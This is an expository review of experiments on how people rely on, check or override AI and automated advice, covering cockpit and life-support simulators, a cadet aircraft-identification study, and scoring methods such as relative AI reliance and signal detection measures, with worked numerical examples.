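# Experiments on people working with AI: measuring automation bias, verification and escalation

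## What these experiments measure and how they are set up

Experiments on people working with AI test whether a person accepts a computer system's output, checks it, overrides it or hands the case to someone else. Psychologists ran early versions with pilots in the 1990s, and researchers have since tested doctors, crowdworkers, army cadets and programmers. Many organisations let an AI system advise or act on the understanding that a human stays in charge, but this protects people only if the human notices when the system is wrong. A human-level finding is a measured result about how people behave when they use or oversee a system. A machine-level safeguard is a protection built into the system itself, such as an automated check that blocks risky actions. Much of the practical interest is in whether human-level findings can justify machine-level safeguards.

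### One trial, and the terms it needs

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or the enemy's. Each cadet completed ten rounds, with ten seconds, or seven in some rounds, to identify the aircraft from the taper of its wing, the shape of the wing tip, and the tail. A cadet who correctly answered "friendly" might then be told that an AI algorithm had identified an enemy aircraft, and could keep or change her answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public, aged 25 or younger, who had done the same task three years earlier.

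If the cadet switches to "enemy", she makes a commission error, meaning she acts on wrong advice from the system. This error reflects automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or its silence, instead of checking the available evidence oneself. Following the system's silence leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) give the example of a pilot on autopilot who fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter reading clearly does not match the flight plan. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft experiment could not produce this kind of error, because respondents who received no advice answered only once.

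Verification is anything a person does to gather evidence on whether the output is right before accepting it. Here that would mean looking at the wing again. Escalation is passing the case to another person, or back from machine to person, instead of deciding it. The cadets could not escalate and had to choose between friend and enemy. The AI could not abstain, which means declining to answer when it could have answered. The wrong advice was a seeded error, a mistake the experimenters deliberately put into the output so that they knew what people should catch. A cadet shows appropriate reliance by taking the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, case by case.

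Complacency is an older term from research on automation. It describes people who detect fewer malfunctions when a machine runs a process than when they run it by hand. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, report that researchers still disagree on whether complacency and automation bias are separate, and use the two terms interchangeably. There is some reason to distinguish them, because complacency is slack monitoring, which can go on for hours without harm. Automation bias, according to Jovchevski and colleagues, requires accessible evidence that the system is wrong, so a pilot who follows a bad instruction while every instrument reading is consistent with it has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias.

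Kahn and colleagues applied that requirement by counting automation bias only in the easier rounds, because the harder ones hid a key feature of the aircraft and nobody could have checked the advice. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of the analysed trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Those denominators include trials in which the advice was right, where a commission error could not occur. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, roughly doubled the rates to 18.2% and 8.3%.

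### Advice at once, or after a first answer

The cadet gave her own answer before she saw the AI's advice. Researchers call this setup a judge-advisor system, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes its three stages as an initial prediction, the AI's advice and a final decision. Researchers can compare the first and final answers to measure reliance in several ways. One measure is the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people drop their own answer for the AI's.

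Much of this can't be measured without a first answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that the AI had supposedly extracted, and the worker had to say at once whether it was correct. The study measured undercorrection (the share of wrong figures that a worker let through) and overcorrection (the share of right figures that a worker rejected). Workers caught about 82% of the wrong figures that contained a spelling slip, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of those that broke the accounting rules in the instructions.

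That 31% could mean that people trusted the AI on the hard items, or equally that the rules confused them and they would have picked the same wrong figure unaided. The experiment did not record people's answers before they saw the AI's and had no group working without the AI, so it cannot distinguish people who deferred to the AI from those who would have given the same answer anyway.

A control group working without AI can partly make up for not having people's initial answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which pools data from several experiments, measures acceptance directly where people answered both before and after seeing the advice, and estimates it where they answered only once. As an invented example, suppose that 40% of people working alone disagree with the AI on a case, but only 10% of those who see its advice do. The advice has then reduced disagreement by 30 of a possible 40 percentage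 points, so the estimated acceptance rate is 75%. This estimate applies to the group and doesn't show which individuals the advice swayed.

But asking people for a first answer before showing them the advice changes the behaviour under study. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites earlier research which found that people are less likely to follow incorrect advice once they have made a decision. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses this to argue for the two-step format, because people who see the advice alongside the question have less incentive to engage, which can produce artificially high rates of over-reliance. Whether those rates are artificial depends on the workplace. The two-step format resembles the situation of a student who tries a problem before consulting a chatbot, but the higher rate may be the realistic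 one for a doctor whose software has marked the scan before she opens it.

Whether people see the AI's advice from the start or first decide alone varies with what the researchers want to measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used the two-step format and 4 used simultaneous advice, with some using both. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) covers a wider set of 370 effect sizes from human-AI experiments, of which 236 involved simultaneous advice and 114 involved people deciding alone first. The studies focused on reliance therefore mostly use the format that tends to reduce over-reliance. Only 8 of the 370 effect sizes came from setups where people could request help when they wanted it, and only 2 from setups where the system carried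 out its own solution unless the person vetoed it.

### Who is compared with whom

Researchers can give the AI to some people and withhold it from others, or have each person work some cases with it and some without. The within-person design compares people with themselves, which cancels out differences in skill, but it assumes that using the AI on one case doesn't affect how the person handles the next.

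Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show what happens when that assumption fails. They break the effect of an AI tool on a person's case number *t* into parts:

- The immediate effect, δ, compares the outcome when the person gets the AI for the first time at case *t* with the outcome when they have never had it.
- The habituation effect, Δ, compares having had the AI on every case up to and including *t* with getting it for the first time at *t*.
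- The global effect, τ, compares having had it on every case with never having had it, so that τ = δ + Δ.
- The skilling effect, λ, compares a person who loses the AI at case *t*, after using it until then, with one who never had it.

If unaided doctors get 70% of cases right, doctors using the tool for the first time get 80%, and those who have used it for months get 74%, then δ is 10 points, Δ is minus 6 and τ is 4. A trial that reported only τ would not show the 6-point decline, which a better interface might have prevented.

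When an experiment randomly decides whether the AI appears in each case, with equal odds, the "unaided" cases come from someone who has been using the tool half the time and may have grown careless or wary. The aided cases come from someone with only half the exposure that full deployment would bring. Wang and Baiocchi show that the resulting estimates are biased under three plausible patterns: growing automation bias, growing alert fatigue (people start to ignore warnings), and gradual learning of when to trust the tool. Of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed, 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They propose giving the AI to some people throughout and to others never, and having the rest start or stop at staggered times, though this makes the estimates noisier.

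Each person in the aircraft experiment saw a mix of conditions, so the problem applies in principle, but it is probably small in a survey with a median length of 12 minutes. An experiment this short also cannot measure a habit that builds up over months. Most of the 370 effect sizes have the same limitation, since 332 came from a single session.

The choice of comparison arms also affects what a trial can establish. An arm in which people work alone shows how many of the errors would have happened without the AI. Kahn and colleagues included rounds without advice but did not let respondents revise their answers in them, so those rounds do not show how often people change an answer merely because they are asked twice. Any claim about team performance, meaning how the person and AI together compare with each working alone, also requires an arm with the AI alone. Without it, researchers cannot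 tell whether a doctor who improves with the AI still does worse than the AI by itself. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds a demanding benchmark, the best result achievable by combining the person's information with the AI's. Researchers can compute it only if they recorded the person's own prediction before giving the advice.

Including advice from a human tests whether people defer to machines in particular or to advice in general. In the aircraft experiment, half of the advice was labelled as coming from a human analyst, and neither the cadets nor the matched public switched their answers significantly more often for the AI. Some of the automation bias measured in the experiment may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

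### Real or simulated AI, natural or seeded errors

Beck and colleagues simulated the AI in the emissions experiment by writing its figures themselves, a method called Wizard of Oz. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 15 used a real AI system and 7 a simulated one. Simulation lets researchers control which errors appear and when. A real system makes the mistakes that people will actually encounter, but a good one makes few, so a study that relies on natural errors needs many cases and an independent way of knowing the right answer.

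Beck and colleagues modelled their seeded errors on four kinds that language models had made on similar documents: the wrong year, the wrong category of emissions, a garbled number, and a breach of the rules. They also preregistered the study, filing a dated public record of its hypotheses and approach before collecting data.

Researchers who seed errors can choose the type of error more easily than they can set a realistic frequency. The advice was wrong in half of the aircraft experiment's advice conditions, and four of the seven figures on which Beck and colleagues scored their workers were wrong. Few organisations would keep a system that erred so often. The error rate probably matters, because an earlier review that Kahn and colleagues quote found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. An experiment with many errors may therefore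 understate automation bias with a system that is right 99 times in 100. Beck and colleagues varied the system's early record by making its first three figures all right or all wrong, and saw no meaningful difference in workers' results on the next seven. But three figures are a short record, and the design did not ensure that workers noticed the errors in them.

The participants are often stand-ins for real users too. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 2 used people with experience of the domain or of AI.

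### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person accepts a wrong output without looking at the evidence against it. In the strong form, the person sees that the evidence contradicts the output but follows the system anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as close to complacency and akin to negligence, and the strong form as deference, in which the person treats the system's judgement as more authoritative than their own.

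Their example of the weak form is a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in simulated software. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect advice raised commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3% compared with no advice. Students made commission errors partly because they looked at less of the information that could have verified the advice. Their example of the strong form is a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own independent assessment with the AI's. In 38 of those 67, the independent assessment had been better.

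A final answer alone doesn't reveal either form. To detect the weak form, researchers have to record verification, such as which results the student opened or which gauge the pilot looked at. They can do this even when the advice is shown from the start. To detect the strong form, they need proof that the person already held the contrary view. The simplest proof is a correct first answer that the person then abandons, which is usually called a *negative consultation*. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on computational pathology, traces its use as a measure of automation bias to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. The distinction matters in practice because software that makes a doctor open the lab results before accepting a prescription ought to reduce weak automation bias but could leave the strong form untouched.

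A sceptic could object that the pathologists may have deferred to the AI because they were unsure of themselves, which is sensible when the system is good. Rosbach and colleagues did not control for confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well placed when it matches the system's real performance, however confident the user feels. They also cite a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues in which players first judged, from a partner's record, whether the partner would cooperate. Among players who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those advised to cooperate when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

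The trust game is good evidence that the strong form exists. The reply is less convincing as a way of reading any particular reversal. By its own standard the gains count too, and in 29 of the 67 reversals the pathologists did better by following the AI's advice. Deference hurt them only modestly more often than it helped. The aircraft data raise the same doubt. In the untimed practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about what they would get by guessing between two answers. A member of the public who drops a first answer for the AI's may therefore be giving up very little. The gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but asking people how confident they were before they saw the advice would have addressed the doubt more directly.

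### The 2026 safety report's summary

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that people over-rely on automated outputs and discount contrary information in settings from aviation to AI-assisted medical diagnosis. They add that the extent of this appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. Their main example is the experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they held favourable attitudes toward AI. They also note a lack of long-term evidence.

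The example is weaker than it sounds. The attitudes come from a survey that fewer than half of the workers had taken, and attitudes can't be assigned at random, so that part is a correlation. The effort part was randomised, with some workers required to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This made them less likely to reject the AI's figures, whether wrong or right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher than the other workers' in the raw data (68% against 66%) but no different in the regression.

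## Cockpit and process-control simulators: missed events, wrong advice and skipped checks

In the early simulator experiments, every participant had the information needed to catch the machine's mistakes. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who flew a simulated aircraft with a computer that monitored its systems and recommended actions to students who flew without one. The flight instruments were always right, so students who followed bad advice had the correct information on the same screen.

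### The simulated flight

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their own aircraft, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map and another whenever a gauge moved into its red zone. If a student didn't respond to a gauge within ten seconds, it returned to normal and the student had missed the event. The eight flights contained 100 of these events.

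Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It stayed silent at six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at another six. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events where it stayed silent, while students without an aid missed 0.18 (3%). (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six leaves 59%.) Because the unaided group rarely missed these events, nearly all of the aided group's omission errors came from having the aid. The scoring was lenient to both groups, because pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing the event.

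Commission errors were more common. On average, the students followed the aid's wrong instructions 3.92 times out of six, or 65%. Only one student never followed them, and 23% followed them every time. The unaided group had no advice to follow, so it has no equivalent rate.

Asked afterwards, the students guessed on average that the aid had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. Every student who had the aid remembered that the gauges were accurate. These answers don't support the explanation that the students erred because they thought too highly of the aid. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. Students who estimated that the aid failed more often made fewer errors. Skitka's text states the reverse, but the correlations in her table between errors and the estimated percentage of failures are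 negative.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the result as a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design. That is fair for the events where the aid failed, but over all 100 events, the students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 and those without it to 83.68. The aided students responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer of the 12 where it failed. An aid can cause a new kind of error and still reduce the total, and whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each error is.

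### Telling people to check

Skitka's second study tested some remedies on 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told a second group that they had to. A third group also had to check, but first learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

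Neither a second crew member nor the "Verify" prompt detectably reduced either kind of error, and nothing detectably reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Students who had learned about the two errors averaged 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must.

The order to verify may have failed because students ignored it, or because they glanced at the gauge and pressed the wrong button anyway. Skitka's data cannot distinguish the two, because the gauges were always visible and the simulator recorded only button presses and joystick movements.

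Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of this kind and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They found it in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams. Skitka's results fit that conclusion only in the sense that explaining the errors to students did not eliminate them. The explanation cut commission errors by about a third, but these students still followed the aid's wrong instructions 43% of the time.

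### Recording the checks themselves

Psychologists in Berlin hid the instruments in a simulator so that they could tell whether people looked at them. The simulator, AutoCAMS, represents a spacecraft's life-support system, which automatically keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within range. When a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve, an alarm comes on and an automated aid displays a diagnosis and a list of recommended actions. The operator then orders the repair. To see a tank level, a flow rate or a graph of recent values, the operator has to click on it, and it disappears after ten seconds. The computer therefore records everything the operator chose to look at.

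Each fault has its own symptoms. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) explain that an operator can confirm or refute most diagnoses from two to four readings. The researchers list those readings in advance for each fault. The verification score is the share of them that the operator opens between acknowledging the alarm and ordering the repair, so opening two of four gives 0.5. Opening irrelevant readings doesn't raise the score, which runs from 0 if the operator opens none of the listed readings to 1 if the operator opens them all.

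Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this method in a 2008 experiment on training. Some trainees saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could fail. Manzey and colleagues report that people who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checking. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it, and most of them had not checked it fully.

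Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report the scores from a companion experiment in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They trained 24 engineering students and later excluded one for not following the procedure. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The 100-minute test included 14 faults. The aid diagnosed the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

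On that last fault, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, far more than the 21% in the Hüper experiment. The reason for the difference is unclear. The companion experiment contained only one wrong diagnosis, so its result may have depended heavily on how hard that error was to notice.

Over the first nine faults, students who would later catch the wrong diagnosis had an average verification score of 0.89, compared with 0.49 for those who would later miss it. The aid was right on all nine, so a student who accepted its diagnoses without checking them made no commission errors, just like a student who tested every one. The click record showed a difference between the students that an error count would have missed, before that difference led to any errors.

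Measuring whether people check is most useful when the system is reliable. If an aid is wrong once in a thousand cases, a researcher may have to watch someone for months to see one commission error, but can score checking on every case. The logs and gaze recordings that researchers collect from programmers have the same advantage.

The gap between 0.89 and 0.49 makes the evidence that the score predicts errors look stronger than it is. Only six students caught the wrong diagnosis. The students chose how much to check, so those who checked more may also have been better at reading the instruments. The score also failed to predict omission errors. Students who overlooked the first fault that the aid missed had not looked at the instruments significantly less beforehand than those who noticed it.

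### Looking at the evidence and following the aid anyway

Of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the companion experiment, 80% had skipped at least some of the checks. The other 20% had opened every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong, but still ordered the repair it recommended. They were only three or four people, but they show that a perfect verification score does not guarantee a correct decision.

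Parasuraman and Manzey's review analyses both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. Psychologists had usually studied them separately, treating complacency as a problem of monitoring and automation bias as a problem of judgement. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An operator who accepts a diagnosis without opening the readings has withdrawn attention in much the same way.

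Manzey and colleagues suggest two explanations for why some operators open the readings and still follow the aid's wrong advice. They may understand that the readings contradict the aid and decide to believe the aid, or they may look at the readings without taking in what they mean. Only the first is the strong form of automation bias. Researchers cannot distinguish the two from a click record, which shows only what was on the screen.

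Forcing operators to open the readings would not help those who look at a contradictory reading without taking it in, or those who notice the contradiction and side with the aid anyway. The first group might benefit from a display that puts the aid's diagnosis next to the reading that contradicts it. The second group needs some reason to trust the instruments more.

### Which failures people prepare for

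The companion experiment also tested whether seeing one kind of failure makes people careful in general. During training, half of the students worked with an aid that failed to announce two of ten faults, and the other half with an aid that worked perfectly. In the test, students who had experienced the missed faults looked at the instruments more often while no alarm was on (19.06 clicks a minute, compared with 14.43). When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of them overlooked it too, compared with 80% of the others. By the second missed fault the figures were 18% and 22%, so the second group had learned almost as much from a single failure during the test as the first group had learned in training.

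None of this made the students more careful about the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings and followed the wrong diagnosis at nearly the same rate. Bahner and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment from the same laboratory that found the reverse pattern. Trainees who had met wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the instruments more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to learn which function of a machine is unreliable and to go on trusting the rest, which is sensible if the functions are independent. Trainees therefore need to meet every important kind of failure, since learning about one kind does not make them more careful about the others.

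An aid that warns of collisions can err by raising false alarms or by missing real threats, and designers can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Research on warnings distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is taking no precautions while it is silent. In a simulated drone collision avoidance task, Jackson, Sato and colleagues examined how an aid's tendency toward false alarms or misses affects trust and dependence (*Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, *Human Factors*, February 2026). *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (2025), a set of slides by a co-author of the drone study, concludes that this tendency can systematically change how people depend on an aid. Two aids with the same overall accuracy may therefore need different safeguards.

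How much the aid does for the operator may also matter. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. One aid identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and the other also recommended a response. Pilots did better with either aid than with none when its information was correct, and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information did more harm with the aid that recommended a response. The harm came mainly from pilots following the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

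Manzey and colleagues did not find this pattern in their own experiment with 56 engineering students in the life-support simulation. They compared an aid that only diagnosed the fault, one that also recommended actions, and one that carried out the actions once the operator confirmed them. Automation bias appeared regardless of how much the aid did, so the evidence does not yet show that limiting an aid to diagnosis protects people from its mistakes.

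### When skipping a check is reasonable

All of this treats an unopened reading as a shortcoming, but a low verification score may be a sign of good judgement. If an aid is nearly always right, an operator who tests every diagnosis spends most of her effort confirming what she already knows, and her other tasks may matter more.

Bahner and colleagues compare what operators look at with a normative model, a statement of what someone should look at, and credit the idea to Moray and Inagaki. Their model lists the readings needed to establish whether a diagnosis is right, but doesn't consider whether establishing this is worth the effort. A score of 0.6 therefore means that verification was incomplete, not necessarily that the operator made a mistake.

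A better standard weighs the effort of checking against the harm from an error. Suppose the aid is wrong with probability *q*, acting on a wrong output does harm *L*, a check takes effort *c*, measured on the same scale as *L*, and a check always reveals the error. Checking is then worthwhile when *qL* is greater than *c*, which means the harm must be more than 1/*q* times the effort. For an aid that is wrong once in 100 cases, the harm must be more than 100 times the effort. If checks sometimes fail to reveal the error, as they did for the students who opened every reading, the harm must be greater still.

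By this standard, the students in the life-support simulation were not clearly careless. The aid gave 12 diagnoses in the test and one was wrong. Ordering the wrong repair wasted about a minute, plus the trouble of controlling the system by hand. If a full check took 15 seconds (an assumed figure), checking all 12 diagnoses would have taken three minutes and saved little more than one. The checks would be worth the time for a crew who would run out of oxygen after a wrong repair.

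The objection is harder to apply to the flight simulator, where checking an instruction took only a glance at a gauge. The aid's instructions were wrong 6% of the time, so checking was worthwhile if an error was more than about 17 times as bad as the effort of a glance. The students themselves thought that about 18% of the instructions were wrong, which lowers that threshold to between five and six times. If they were saving effort for something more useful, there should have been some sign of it. But the students with the aid were not significantly better at the joystick task, and they found the experiment just as difficult as the others did.

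Some evidence suggests that people adjust their checking to the stakes. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer varied the perceived risk of a situation and the kind of error an alarm system tended to make. When the system was prone to false alarms, people re-checked more often if the risk was high, both after alarms and after all-clear indications. So checking depends on more than diligence, and a person who skips checks in a laboratory might still make them in a real control room.

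The error rate in an experiment also affects whether skipping a check is reasonable. Previous experiments used unrealistically high error rates of around 30%, according to slides by the drone study's co-author. At that rate, a check is worthwhile if missing an error is a little over three times as bad as having to check, so almost anyone who skips it looks negligent. Skipping the check could be quite defensible with an aid that fails once in 1,000 cases, unless the failure is catastrophic.

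Whether the aid helped overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If an error when the aid fails is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an error at a routine event, the aided students in Skitka's experiment would have been better off without the aid. The experiment does not provide that ratio, because the students took part for course credit and lost nothing by pressing the wrong button. Anyone who cites the 65% commission rate as a reason to require checks in a real cockpit needs to estimate the ratio from real cockpits.

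## Scoring reliance from answers given before and after advice

Researchers measure how advice affects people's decisions by comparing their answers before and after they see the advice. Clicks and glances show only whether people looked at the evidence. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of scores for this comparison, and Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 studies they reviewed take this approach.

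The scores leave out every case in which the person and the AI gave the same answer at the start. If the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on herself or on the AI, and if she drops it she is hardly relying on either. That leaves two kinds of disagreement, with one score for each:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which she ends up right.
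- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which she stays right.

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to score 1 on both in practice, because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot.

### A worked example

Suppose a doctor judges 100 scans as normal or abnormal, sees an AI's verdict on each, and then gives a final answer. Before the advice, the cases fall out like this:

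| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor first right | 58 | 12 |
| Doctor first wrong | 22 | 8 |

The doctor alone is right on 70 scans and the AI on 80. Of the 22 scans where only the AI is right, she switches to its answer on 15, so her RAIR is 15/22, or 68%. Of the 12 where only she is right, she keeps her answer on 7, so her RSR is 7/12, or 58%. Both are right on another 58. If she never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, she finishes with 58 + 15 + 7 = 80 right answers, the same as the AI alone. The most she could get right by choosing between her own answer and the AI's is 92, because both are wrong on the other eight.

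Her final answers agree with the AI's on 86 scans, but that count overstates how much she relied on it. She had already given the same answer as the AI on 66 of those scans before she saw its verdict, and she switched to its answer on only 20.

Studies that don't record a first answer often report how many wrong recommendations people accept. By that measure, this doctor would have an over-reliance rate of 65%, because she accepted 13 of 20. In eight of those 13 cases she had made the same mistake unaided, and in the other five she changed a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

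Schemmer and colleagues also give a condition for the person and AI together to beat the AI alone. The person must save more right answers by rejecting bad advice than they lose by rejecting good advice. For this doctor, that means RSR × 12 > (1 − RAIR) × 22. Both sides equal seven, so the pair ties with the AI. Meeting the condition doesn't establish that the pair beats the better of the person and the AI, since the person might have done better still without advice.

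### Following often and following well

The doctor's final accuracy of 80% reflects both how often she follows the AI when they disagree and how well she chooses when to follow it. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman separate the two. Their reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer, here 20 of 34, or 59%.

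Someone who switched just as often but at random would get about 13 of the 22 cases where only the AI was right (22 × 20/34) and about 5 of the 12 where only she was right (12 × 14/34). Adding the 58 gives an accuracy of about 76%. The doctor's ability to tell good advice from bad therefore raises her accuracy by about four points, to what it would have been if she had accepted all of the AI's advice.

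Guo and colleagues compare real people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who has to choose between the person's first answer and the AI's. If she can't look at individual cases, she does best by always following whichever is more accurate overall. Her score is then the *rational baseline*, which is 80 in the example. If she can look at individual cases and correctly interprets all the information in each one, she reaches the *rational benchmark*, which can't exceed 92 here.

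To split the shortfall, they add a rational decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. With perfect information, she would spend her 20 acceptances on cases where only the AI was right, keep the first answer in the other 14 disagreements, and score 90. The doctor's losses, as shares of the 12 points between baseline and benchmark, are then:

- Reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too seldom: (92 − 90)/12, or 17%.
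- Discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong occasions: (90 − 80)/12, or 83%.

These figures assume that the information in each case reveals who is right, which it often won't. Suppose the scans can at best separate the disagreements into two groups, one of 20 cases in which the AI is right 17 times and one of 14 in which it is right 5 times. The rational decision-maker would follow the AI in the first group and the doctor in the second, getting 17 + 9 = 26 of the disagreements right and scoring 84 overall. The doctor is now four points below the benchmark instead of 12. The whole gap is discrimination loss, because she follows the AI exactly as often as the rational decision-maker does.

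Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, online workers answered law-school admission test questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, which suggests that explanations should help people tell its good answers from its bad ones rather than change how much they trust the AI overall.

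However, the method favours that result. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the reliance level. In the example, the doctor wrongly accepts five recommendations and wrongly refuses seven, and only the difference of two counts as reliance loss. The main analysis used a benchmark that treats every outcome as predictable, so people who make both kinds of mistake will mostly show discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues report that they reached the same conclusions with a coarser benchmark that doesn't assume this.

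### The comparison with signal detection

Psychologists make a similar separation in signal detection theory, which they use to analyse tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. *Sensitivity* is how well a listener distinguishes the tone from the noise, and the *criterion* is how much evidence she requires before reporting one. The theory can be applied to advice by treating a disagreement in which the AI is right as the tone, and switching to the AI's answer as reporting a tone. The hit rate is then RAIR and the false-alarm rate is 1 − RSR.

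With *z* converting a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, the usual formulas are:

- Sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)
- Criterion: *c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The doctor has a hit rate of 68% and a false-alarm rate of 42%, so her *d′* is about 0.68, where 0 means no ability to tell good advice from bad. Her *c* is about −0.13, a slight lean towards switching. Adding RAIR and RSR is a quick check that needs no *z*-scores. A person who switches at random with probability *p* has a RAIR of *p* and an RSR of 1 − *p*, which add up to 100%. The doctor's add up to about 127%.

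Sensitivity corresponds roughly to discrimination loss and the criterion to reliance loss, but the two approaches can give different answers for how often a person should follow the AI. A decision-maker with perfect information would follow it in 22 of the 34 disagreements, so by that standard the doctor's 20 is slightly too few. But because the doctor lacks perfect information and the AI is right in most of the disagreements, her best policy at her present sensitivity is to follow it in about 28, if her judgements fit the standard equal-variance signal detection model.

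That policy counts as over-reliance when measured against the perfectly informed decision-maker, although it is the best she can do given how well she tells good advice from bad. It would raise her accuracy by only about one point, to 81%. She would have to get better at recognising bad advice to come much closer to 92%.

### Spotting fake hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues tested their scores on 200 people recruited online, one of whom they later excluded. For each of 16 hotel reviews, participants judged whether it was genuine or fake, saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. The AI was 86% accurate on reviews of this kind, but the researchers picked the 16 so that it was right on half of them. One group saw only the verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

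| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The difference in RAIR was borderline (*p* = 0.05), and the difference in RSR was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 71.9% as a sign that people without the highlights were good at recognising wrong advice. But these people rejected most of the wrong advice because they rejected most advice of any kind. Their two scores add up to 101.5%, almost exactly what they would get by switching at random in three disagreements out of ten.

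With highlights, the sum rises to 108.3%, so they may have helped people discriminate a little. But each person saw only about four disagreements of each kind, which makes individual scores very coarse. Even the doctor's RSR, based on 12 cases, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32% to 81%.

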